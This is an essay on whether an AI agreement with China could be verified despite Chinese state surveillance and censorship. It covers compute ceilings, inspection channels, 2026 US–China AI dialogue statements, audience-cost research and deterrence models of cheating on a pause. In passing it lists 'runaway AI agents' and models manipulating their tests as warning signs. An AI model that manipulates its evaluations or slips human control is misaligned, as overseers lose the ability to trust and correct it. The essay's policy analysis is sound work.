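# Chinese state surveillance and the international oversight of AI developed in China

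## What international oversight would require and how China's party-state controls information

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) would require governments to make commitments to one another about the AI their companies build, and to have some way of learning whether the others keep them. The United States and China are home to nearly all the developers of the strongest models, so most proposals depend on whether those two governments could believe each other. From abroad, China's compliance would be the harder of the two to confirm. The party-state (the Chinese Communist Party together with the government it directs) watches its citizens closely, censors what they can say and read, tells foreigners little about its strategic industries and punishes people who tell them more. Together, these practices are called information control. They may make some ways of checking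 an AI agreement with China impossible, but others would probably still work.

### A ceiling on one training run

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that no developer may use more than 10²⁶ operations of compute to train a single model. Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models, and engineers count it in arithmetic operations. In a training run, thousands of these chips process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. The Biden administration wanted American developers to report runs above the same figure. A ceiling that high concerns only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An American official now wants to know whether a laboratory in Hangzhou, the home city of DeepSeek and Alibaba, has kept to it.

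The total number of operations in a training run equals the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the laboratory achieves, times the length of the run in seconds. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under American licence is the H200, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. An H200 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, in the number format commonly used for training. If the laboratory achieves 40% of that peak, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the ceiling after about 290 days. With 50,000 chips, it takes about 58 days.

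An official could also calculate this number from the sizes of the model and its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, in the data: two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data therefore takes almost exactly 10²⁶ operations. The official could compare the two sets of figures, and a large mismatch would show that something was wrong, but both sets come from the laboratory.

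Even if a laboratory reports its figures honestly, the treaty has to specify whether the count includes reinforcement learning after the main run, the compute spent on generating artificial training data, and failed attempts. It also has to cover a laboratory that stops just short of the ceiling and passes the half-finished model to a sister company to continue training. An official who counted every chip in Zhejiang province could still miss a run that used chips outside China, since Chinese companies can rent computing power in overseas data centres. The same Reuters report notes that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in those centres three days before the two presidents met in November 2026.

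The official could draw on five sources. The easiest to obtain is a promise from Beijing, which has some value if breaking it would harm Beijing's interests. Next are reports in which the laboratory or its regulator declares what it trained and on what. Records such as electricity bills, chip invoices and the logs of the run itself are better evidence, because people made them for other purposes and would have to falsify many of them consistently. Inspectors could also visit the data centre, which arms controllers call on-site inspection. Finally, an insider, such as an engineer who worked on a second, undeclared run, might disclose it.

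The remaining channels depend less on people in China talking. States can use satellites, sensors and intelligence agencies to look for large buildings with heavy power use and cooling. When a state uses its own means of this kind from outside the other's territory, they are called national technical means. Devices in the chips or the data centre could also log how much computation took place, ideally without exposing the model.

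In a trust-based agreement, the parties rely on each other's word, reports and interests, with no independent check. A verification-based agreement lets each party check the other's compliance by agreed means, such as inspections, access to records or monitoring devices. Satellites and informants don't fit neatly into either category, because a government can use them without the other party's permission. They provide a limited check even on a trust-based agreement.

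A Chinese official inspecting a laboratory in San Francisco would face the same list and would also find it difficult. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute from its 2023 technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. American companies have trade secrets, the American government has military ones, and access good enough to prove that a training run stayed under the ceiling might reveal some of both. This transparency-security trade-off would exist even between two perfectly open democracies, and China's information control is an additional obstacle.

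### The institutions and their tools

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and of AI services for the public. It is both a government agency and a Party office. The same staff, under a different name, serve a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs. A company that wants to launch a chatbot files details of its model with the CAC, which can also order the company's posts taken down. The CAC is therefore both the natural counterpart for foreigners in talks on AI safety and China's chief internet censor.

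The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, roughly equivalent to the CIA combined with the part of the FBI that catches spies. Since 2023 it has used a public account on WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, to urge people to report suspected spies. An engineer considering talking to a foreign inspector would think of the MSS before any other agency.

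The police, under the Ministry of Public Security, manage identity cards, household registration, much of the camera network and the units that patrol the internet. Under rules from 2018, they may enter the machine rooms of companies that provide internet and data-centre services and carry out security inspections. China therefore already has a form of on-site inspection for data centres, but the inspectors are Chinese police and their findings go to Chinese officials.

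The Party also has committees inside companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In private firms, which include most of the leading AI developers, the committee has weaker formal powers, and outside observers disagree about how much it influences the company. The committees at least give the Party a presence inside these firms, but it is unclear whether their members could tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

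Most of China's surveillance tools identify individuals. Real-name registration requires a verified identity to buy a SIM card or open a social media account, so the police can tie a message to a person. Camera networks, known as Skynet in the cities and Sharp Eyes in the countryside, let them tie movements to a person too, in many places with face recognition. Network operators must by law give technical help to the police and the MSS, and because WeChat does not encrypt messages end to end, the company can hand them over. The national internet filter blocks most foreign apps that do use such encryption. Surveillance is less complete than its reputation suggests, because ministries and provinces keep separate databases and guard them from each other, but someone planning to leak a secret could not rely on these gaps.

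None of these tools measures compute. Camera footage of an engineer entering a building at two in the morning doesn't show how many operations the chips performed that night. Beijing has to learn what its laboratories train from filings, power data, chip purchases and direct questions. Because it has so much leverage over companies, it can get good answers to direct questions if it knows which ones to ask.

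### Watching, withholding and punishing

Discussions of China and AI tend to group at least three separate obstacles together as "surveillance" or "secrecy", but these obstacles damage different channels of information.

Surveillance of people gives Beijing information. In the Hangzhou case, it makes it harder for an insider to report to a foreign official, because the insider would have to use a phone registered in their own name or travel past cameras to a meeting. It does no direct harm to most of the other channels, and it may help them. A party-state that can monitor its companies is better able to hold them to a ceiling it has agreed to, and to notice a rogue project that a less watchful government would miss. That should reassure people who worry mainly about Chinese companies cheating without Beijing's knowledge, but not people who worry about Beijing itself cheating, because the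 same tools help keep a programme secret.

China can withhold information from outsiders without surveillance. A regulator can leave a figure out of a report, a ministry can refuse a visa, or a company can decline to show its logs. This makes reports, records and inspections less reliable. It is also the least specific to China of the three, since the United States, for example, restricts access to its nuclear weapons laboratories. Governments can negotiate about withholding, and they have often agreed to open particular sites or hand over particular data while keeping everything else closed. A treaty could list the data centres and documents that Beijing would have to show.

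Punishing disclosure is harder to negotiate away, because it frightens people who hold the information legitimately, such as data-centre managers, auditors and local officials. When they cannot tell exactly what the law forbids, they keep quiet even about things the state never meant to hide. This can produce false reports that nobody in Beijing ordered. A manager who accidentally exceeds the ceiling has reasons to conceal it from a superior, and the superior has reasons not to ask, so foreign ministry diplomats may unknowingly report wrong figures. Insiders who disclose information also risk punishment, because surveillance makes it likely that the authorities will identify them.

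A treaty clause can open records to inspectors, but it can do much less to persuade an engineer that speaking is safe. Satellites and monitoring devices do not depend on frightened employees telling the truth. However, builders can hide things from satellites, and devices work only if Beijing agrees to their installation and does not tamper with them afterwards.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

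A compute ceiling remains hypothetical. In public, the two governments have got as far as agreeing to talk and to warn each other.

US and Chinese officials first met specifically on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before President Biden left office. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was purely trust-based because it included no means of verification.

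President Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years, revived discussion of the subject. A Fudan University (2026) commentary published ten days later called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" and credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. This is a favorable but vague assessment from a Chinese source. The concrete steps came in September.

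On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Bessent, however, told CNBC that he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He said he wanted to start on protocols for the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the exchange within "consultations on economic and trade issues". AI safety has therefore been discussed as part of trade talks, by a finance minister and an economic vice-premier whose ministries have little experience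 of verifying arms control.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. Each government then issued its own list of results, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which are nearly the same.

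| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits "related to SI" | to exchange views on risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
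| Warnings | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use the term. Trump prefers this word for AI in general, so the difference may only reflect his choice of words. But most people in the field use superintelligence to mean AI well beyond human ability, and by that definition the channel as the White House describes it would cover almost no incident that has happened so far. The discrepancy hardly matters for a forum where officials exchange views, but it would be a serious defect in a treaty with a compute ceiling, where definitions decide which training runs count.

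Neither text sets limits, requires either side to report on compliance or grants a right to inspect. The closest thing to an obligation is the incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns the other of a serious AI accident. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would call for its use. For now, each government decides for itself what its obligations to the other are.

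Some of this modesty comes from mutual suspicion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for stricter regulation of frontier AI, supported by cooperation between the United States and China. As ChinaTechNews.com recounts, Trump at first dismissed fears of existential risk from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to keep America ahead. Governments this suspicious of each other would need a good deal of verification before either accepted a real limit, and would be slow to let the other's inspectors in to do it.

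After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry was polite but gave little information. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that on 28 September its spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue, and stressed the central role of the United Nations. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, apparently without naming it. Spokespeople everywhere deflect such questions, so her reply doesn't support much of a conclusion.

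Washington said more about its hopes. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government's public statements have come to verification, because officials who understand how the other side tests its models can better judge its safety reports. It still falls some way short, since Beijing could share all its testing methods without disclosing any results. China's public summary of the dialogue also did not include such an exchange, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

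It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date. Two days later, Trump and Xi discussed AI, among other things, when they met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Washington may regard that meeting as the exchange, because Bessent had said in September that officials would take up AI risks in Shenzhen, and his November speech presented the summit as a step forward for the dialogue. But five days after the meeting, the caption to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the leading Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. These sources do not confirm that officials held a working session under the Dialogue's own name.

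The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not match well either. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a deal, military uses, the Dialogue or the incident channel. In the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he applied the rule first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which are very different promises. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, says the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, a phrase that appears in neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's. EconoTimes'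 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke the same day against global rules that might constrain the technology.

Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's mentions verification, and neither side has said publicly whether the presidents discussed it. A rule about humans in military decisions would be among the hardest to verify, because it concerns what happens inside a command post in the minutes before an attack. A compute ceiling looks easy by comparison, because it involves large buildings and chips that can be counted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

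## Whether a government that controls information can make credible promises

Without an agreed way of checking, the credibility of a Chinese promise to keep to a compute ceiling depends mainly on how much Beijing would lose by breaking it. Foreign governments can impose part of that loss by retaliating. In much of political science theory, the rest comes from people at home who could punish a leader for breaking a public commitment, and a government that censors the news and jails its critics seems to have few of those. The evidence for this argument is weaker than its popularity suggests, but the argument fits some autocracies much better than others, and China has been moving towards the kind it fits.

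### The audience at home

The theory began with threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who escalates in public and then backs down suffers an audience cost, a penalty at home for breaking a public commitment, which grows as the confrontation goes on. A bluffing leader would rather stop early, so one who keeps escalating is probably serious, and the other side can act on that. Fearon expected democracies to have stronger domestic audiences, and so to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

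The same reasoning applies to treaties, though less well. Suppose an American president agrees to the ceiling and a newspaper then reveals a secret training run. Congress can hold hearings, and voters can remove the president's party. Chinese leaders know this, so they can trust the president's signature a little more. In China, censors could keep the same story out of the news, and nobody runs against the general secretary in an election. On this view, information control removes the audience that would punish a leader for breaking the promise.

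In September 2015, Xi stood beside President Obama at the White House and said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. China later installed missiles there, which it calls defensive, and Xi faced no visible backlash at home. This seems to fit the idea that a government that controls the press can break promises more easily. But most Chinese people who cared about the islands probably wanted them defended, so a free press might have made no difference.

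### Elites who can remove a leader

Jessica Weeks, an American political scientist, replied in 2008 that an autocrat's audience is usually the elite around the leader. In her account, audience costs require that people at home can coordinate to punish the leader, that they think backing down is worse than never having made the commitment, and that foreigners can see the leader is at risk. They do not require elections or a free press. Members of a politburo find out that their leader has backed down regardless of what the newspapers print, and they sometimes punish him. The officials who ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the KGB's support.

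Weeks tested the credibility of threats using military disputes between 1946 and 1999, counting how often the threatened state responded with military action. Credible threats should meet less resistance. When she put all autocracies in one group, democracies met less resistance than autocracies, as Fearon had predicted. When she separated the autocracies by type, the estimated chance of resistance was about 27% for both democracies and single-party states, after controls for power, distance and the issue at stake. It was 48% for personalist rulers, who govern without an elite able to remove them.

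These figures measure how foreigners reacted to threats of force, so they are indirect evidence about promises. But they undermine the simple claim that censorship leaves a government with no audience. The next question is which type China now belongs to.

Two tests for a personalist regime are whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus and whether high office depends on the leader's favour. Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, the answer to both was mostly no. Xi has since created a national security commission, which he chairs. He had the presidential term limit removed in 2018, took a third term as Party leader in 2022 and filled the top Party committee with allies. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces.

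Some analysts read such purges as proof that nobody can challenge Xi, and others as a sign that he fears somebody might. The disagreement hardly matters to a foreign government deciding whether to believe him, because Weeks's third condition is that outsiders can see the leader's vulnerability, and they can't. The elite mechanism that made post-Mao China look about as credible as a democracy has probably weakened a good deal.

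Research on treaties supports a similar conclusion. Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, compared how often different regimes sign international agreements and how often they comply. Most types of autocracy differed little or not at all from democracies, but regimes in which one person dominates a ruling party, which she calls bossism, were more likely to sign and less likely to comply. Chyzh published before Xi abolished the term limit, so putting today's China in that category is an inference, though a straightforward one. If it is correct, Beijing's willingness to sign an AI agreement would be weak evidence that it would comply.

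Chyzh also found that every type of government was less likely to comply when its partner was a boss. Both Washington and a personalist Beijing would then be less likely to comply with a treaty between them.

### Protest as a signal, and its limits

Ordinary citizens may affect a government's credibility even where they cannot vote. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that Beijing can signal its intentions by how it handles anti-foreign protests. Foreigners can learn from whether it allows them, because protests may turn against the government but repressing them is politically damaging. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing let crowds besiege American diplomatic buildings, which made concessions harder at home and its anger more believable. When an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter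 in 2001, Beijing kept protesters off the streets. According to the publisher's description on ChinaFile, Weiss's later book, *Powerful Patriots*, treats such repression as a credible sign of reassurance, since the government sacrifices domestic political support to cooperate.

A Chinese leader could in principle send the same signal about an AI treaty by visibly overruling nationalists who call it a surrender. But the signal depends on repression being difficult, and cameras, real-name accounts and censors have made it much easier to stop a protest before it forms than it was in 2001. As surveillance improves, observers can infer less from the absence of protest about what the government gave up. Weiss's evidence ends in 2012, and the party-state may since have partly deprived itself of this way to signal.

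Chinese citizens seem to mind broken commitments. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian audiences, rhetoric, and propaganda in international crises*, ran two survey experiments in China, one with a hypothetical crisis and one that reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more when their government threatened force and then did nothing. They approved of vague bluster even when no action followed, and approval also rose when propaganda presented restraint now as a route to success later. A government that controls the media can therefore reduce public disapproval for backing down, although it may not eliminate it.

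Audience costs may be small in democracies as well. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined crises since 1945, including Suez, Cuba and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any leaders who had been punished for failing to carry out a threat. Leaders avoided threats they could not back out of, and publics cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. The paper found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader merely for failing to follow through.

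That result seriously weakens the case for relying on domestic audiences to enforce an AI agreement. A secret training run would break a promise to a rival in order to get ahead of it. Many Chinese citizens would be proud of the run if they found out, and so might many Americans if the laboratory were in California. The members of the Chinese elite who knew about a Chinese run would mostly be the people who had approved it. America's advantage is more in exposing violations than in punishing them, because journalists, courts and disgruntled employees make a secret violation more likely to come out. Once it does, the penalty will have to come mainly from the other government.

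### Which facts an autocracy is afraid to publish

If exposure matters more than punishment at home, a government's general habits of disclosure matter too. In *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability*, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2015) offer an explanation for autocrats' secrecy that applies even when they have nothing in particular to hide. Joining a protest is dangerous if few others come and much safer if many do, so each person has to guess what everyone else is thinking. When an official figure shows that the economy has shrunk, citizens learn that the government has failed, and each learns that the others know it too. This shared knowledge makes a large protest possible.

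To test the idea, Hollyer and his co-authors measured how many of 240 economic statistics each government reported to the World Bank, for 125 countries between 1980 and 2010. Autocracies that disclosed more had more strikes and demonstrations, and a higher risk of losing power to a mass revolt or a transition to democracy, but they had fewer coups. The researchers call these associations and do not claim to have proved causation. In democracies, by contrast, transparency was associated with stability.

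The smaller risk of a coup may explain why some autocrats publish anyway. *Why Do Autocrats Disclose?* (2019), by the same three authors, argues that a leader can use the threat of popular unrest to keep rivals in the elite in line, and can increase that threat by releasing information. Personalist dictators and entrenched rulers, who have the least to fear from their elites, were particularly unlikely to disclose. Xi's concentration of power would therefore make his promises less credible by weakening both the elite that might punish him for breaking them and his reason to publish.

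An AI agreement would not have to ask for information that helps citizens organise, however. Knowing the number of chips in a Hangzhou data centre would not help anyone plan a strike. In this theory the harm comes from publication, and Beijing could give compute figures to a treaty partner in confidence. But if an AI system shut down a hospital network or emptied bank accounts, citizens could rally around such a visible failure, and the theory predicts that Beijing would be far more reluctant to report it than to share compute figures. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September may therefore be politically harder for Beijing to use honestly than a declaration of chips, even though it sounds like a smaller commitment.

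Figures that Beijing supplies may be wrong. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time light, which generally increases as an economy grows. In a study published in 2022, he found that autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in light, which suggests that they exaggerate. Local officials' false reports may account for some of the exaggeration in China. His method is useful for an AI agreement because it requires no access to a statistics office, only a physical trace of economic activity that governments cannot edit. Electricity use and waste heat could provide similar evidence of large training runs.

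### American promises as seen from Beijing

Chinese officials also have reasons to doubt that the United States would keep to a treaty. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and it has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. The Iranian case is probably the most discouraging for a government considering inspections, because the United States left even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Trump had campaigned against the deal, so the domestic audience that should have made the American commitment credible had partly rewarded him for ending it.

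These withdrawals were public, and several followed an exit procedure written into the agreement. Washington mainly fears that Beijing would agree to a ceiling and secretly exceed it, while Beijing has more reason to fear that Washington would openly leave if the next president wanted to. Inspections help with secret cheating but not with open withdrawal. To address withdrawal, a treaty would need long notice periods, or benefits that a departing party loses at once.

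Beijing also suspects the motives behind calls for an AI slowdown. In September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted that Chinese cooperation would eventually be needed, but was openly seeking to widen the American lead.

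That description of the tension in the essay is fair, whatever one thinks of the commerce ministry's conclusion. Other Chinese reactions were cruder. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Party-run *Global Times*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no American company would slow down and said they all wanted others to. State media choose whom to quote, so such comments show what the Party wants people to hear and only indirectly what its negotiators believe.

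Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a private conversation that shows the same suspicion. Its columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that, even after the Cuban crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took more than ten years to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. Americans who cite arms control as an encouraging precedent may remind Chinese officials of how a rival communist party lost power.

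Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Chinese officials fear Washington will use AI safety to justify blacklists and export controls because they have watched it use national security that way. A social media account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV had warned of this before the talks. In July, Xi said that AI must stay under human control, and in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke concludes that trust is unrealistic and that the two sides should aim to understand enough about each other's fears and precautions to stop assuming the worst.

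There is some evidence that Beijing has its own reasons to want safer AI. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The group also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year. The growth in research suggests that a trust-based agreement might rest on a real shared interest, but the gaps in published test results suggest that outsiders would have trouble telling whether Chinese companies were acting on it.

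### Making cheating a bad bet

Two governments that distrust each other can still comply if each expects cheating to cost more than it brings in. Let *q* be the chance that the other side detects a violation, *L* the loss to the cheater if caught and *G* the gain from cheating undetected. If complying counts as zero, cheating is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* on average. A party that cares only about this bet complies when

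*qL* ≥ (1 − *q*)*G*, or equivalently *q* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a government would gain 10 from an undetected violation and lose 30 from a detected one, the chance of detection must reach 10/40, or 25%, to deter it. That is much lower than most people have in mind when they say that nobody could verify an AI treaty with China. But the required chance depends heavily on the stakes. If a secret run promised a decisive lead worth 100 and the loss stayed at 30, the chance of detection would have to reach about 77%.

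Mistaken accusations also raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Suppose an honest party has a 10% chance of suffering the loss of 30 because the other side misreads an unexplained building. Complying then carries an average loss of 3, and the required chance of detection rises from 25% to 32.5%. Secrecy therefore harms even a Chinese government that keeps its word, because outsiders who see little will make more mistakes.

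The timing of detection matters at least as much. Suppose Washington would eventually detect 40% of violations, but half of those only after the new model was finished and in use. If late discovery still brought the full loss of 30, as it might with trade sanctions, a cheater caught late would keep the gain of 10 but end up 20 worse off, and cheating would still lose on average. If the finished model made its owner too strong to punish, only violations detected early would be punished. The effective chance of detection would then be 20%, below the 25% needed, and cheating would bring an average gain of 2.

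*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formally models an AI pause in which cheating may be detected too late. Two countries stop advancing their models, and either may restart in secret. The other side's monitors detect cheating at random times, at some average rate, and detection helps only if it comes within the response window, the time before the secret programme catches up with the paused leader. A country that learns of cheating in time punishes it by returning to the race, which it would choose to do anyway because waiting would leave it worse off.

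In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught. The formula above gives 0.7/2.2, so deterrence requires about a 32% chance of timely detection, the same threshold Gan reports. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would escape timely detection 68% of the time. A government that regards one successful breakout as a catastrophe would want far more monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

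The window also shrinks as the pause goes on, because compute keeps growing, doubling every six months in the example. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Longest average wait for a finding that still deters (months) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
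| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

A detection standard that was good enough at the start fails later. If the follower cheats in month 12 and monitors take ten months to find out, they are more than a month too late. Monitoring has to become more intensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, neither country would accept the agreement even at the start.

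Gan invented the national payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The result's sensitivity to monitoring costs is more useful, because information control affects those costs. If Chinese secrecy doubled Washington's cost for each reliable finding, the example would contain no agreement that both sides would sign. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, and it counts only the money spent on monitoring. In practice, findings would be disputed, and inspections would also carry security risks.

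A follower six months behind the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American limits on China's chips therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, because they lengthen the time China would need to catch up. But they are also a large part of why Beijing doubts that Washington wants an agreement for the reasons it gives.

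### Trade threats and agreed brakes

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China, as the follower, will never accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Keeping that threat in the agreement would raise *L* in the inequality. Throttling trade could also still punish cheating that was discovered late, whereas returning to the race would not punish a cheater that had already won it.

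Their diagnosis is persuasive. A ceiling that freezes the current ranking gives the country that is behind more to gain from cheating and little reason to sign. Their remedy is less convincing, mainly because throttling would hurt the United States too. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the cost of decoupling from China at more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade. That figure is for a near-complete break. Partial restrictions would cost less, but Beijing knows which companies and voters would complain. Lawfare notes that Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. During the stalled trade talks of 2025, American farmers were missing out on billions of dollars in soybean sales, according to a Reuters report quoted in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

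Washington's recent record makes its threats less credible. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of trade disruption was already reshaping American strategy, and that Washington had opened chip sales while getting little in return. A year later, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American technology controls as caught between deal-making and robust enforcement, and said a middle course was more likely than either. If Beijing sees a one-in-three chance that Washington would carry out a penalty of 30, the expected penalty if caught is only 10, and the required chance of detection doubles to 50%.

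A threat of throttling gives China a reason to comply only if it believes that trade will flow normally afterwards, and American credibility on that point is poor. Washington's move against overseas data centres just before the Shenzhen summit cannot have improved it. Thorbecke would keep trade and safety entirely separate, and objects to exchanging tariff truces and chip access for promises on safety. That looks unrealistic while finance and trade officials run the talks, but her worry is sound, because a safety agreement obtained by economic pressure would confirm what Chinese state media already say about it. The threat might work better as a penalty written into an agreement that both sides had other reasons to want, with the same penalty for an American breach.

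Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a design that would require less of both governments. She formerly chaired Israel's authority against money laundering and the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering. She argues that Washington and Beijing will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military uses, but that neither gains from losing control of an AI system. They should therefore agree in advance on warning signs rather than set a permanent limit on the pace of development. When those signs show a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards, specified steps in development would slow or stop. She considers perfect verification impossible and says the aim should be to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that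 compliance is the rational choice.

This is the logic of the inequality. Narrowing the agreement to shared dangers helps because it lowers *G*, since a government gains little by secretly building something it could not control. The argument is weaker for capabilities just short of being uncontrollable, where a model is dangerous but also extremely useful, and each side may think its own engineers are more careful than the other's.

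The warning signs are harder to check than a ceiling. Wagman's examples include AI doing a growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, and sharp progress towards biological or cyber weapons. People inside the laboratory would see these first, and outsiders might never see them. Of the signs she lists, only an unusual jump in compute would leave much of a trace for a satellite or chip supplier to detect. She notes that independent evaluators inside companies could provide some of the technical means of checking, but that they do not settle how Washington would know what Beijing was doing. Each government would also have an incentive to decide that its own laboratories had not quite reached the threshold.

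International efforts against money laundering offer only partial guidance. The Financial Action Task Force has no power to punish anyone, but its members review each other's rules and publish lists of countries that fall short. Thousands of banks around the world then become warier of doing business in those countries, which penalizes them without the need for a political decision. An AI pact between two governments would not have thousands of private institutions to enforce it, although the few companies that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them could play a similar part if their governments agreed on the rules beforehand. Even then, someone would first have to establish that a warning sign had appeared in a Chinese laboratory, and the Chinese government might not know.

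## What Beijing knows about its own AI companies and can make them do

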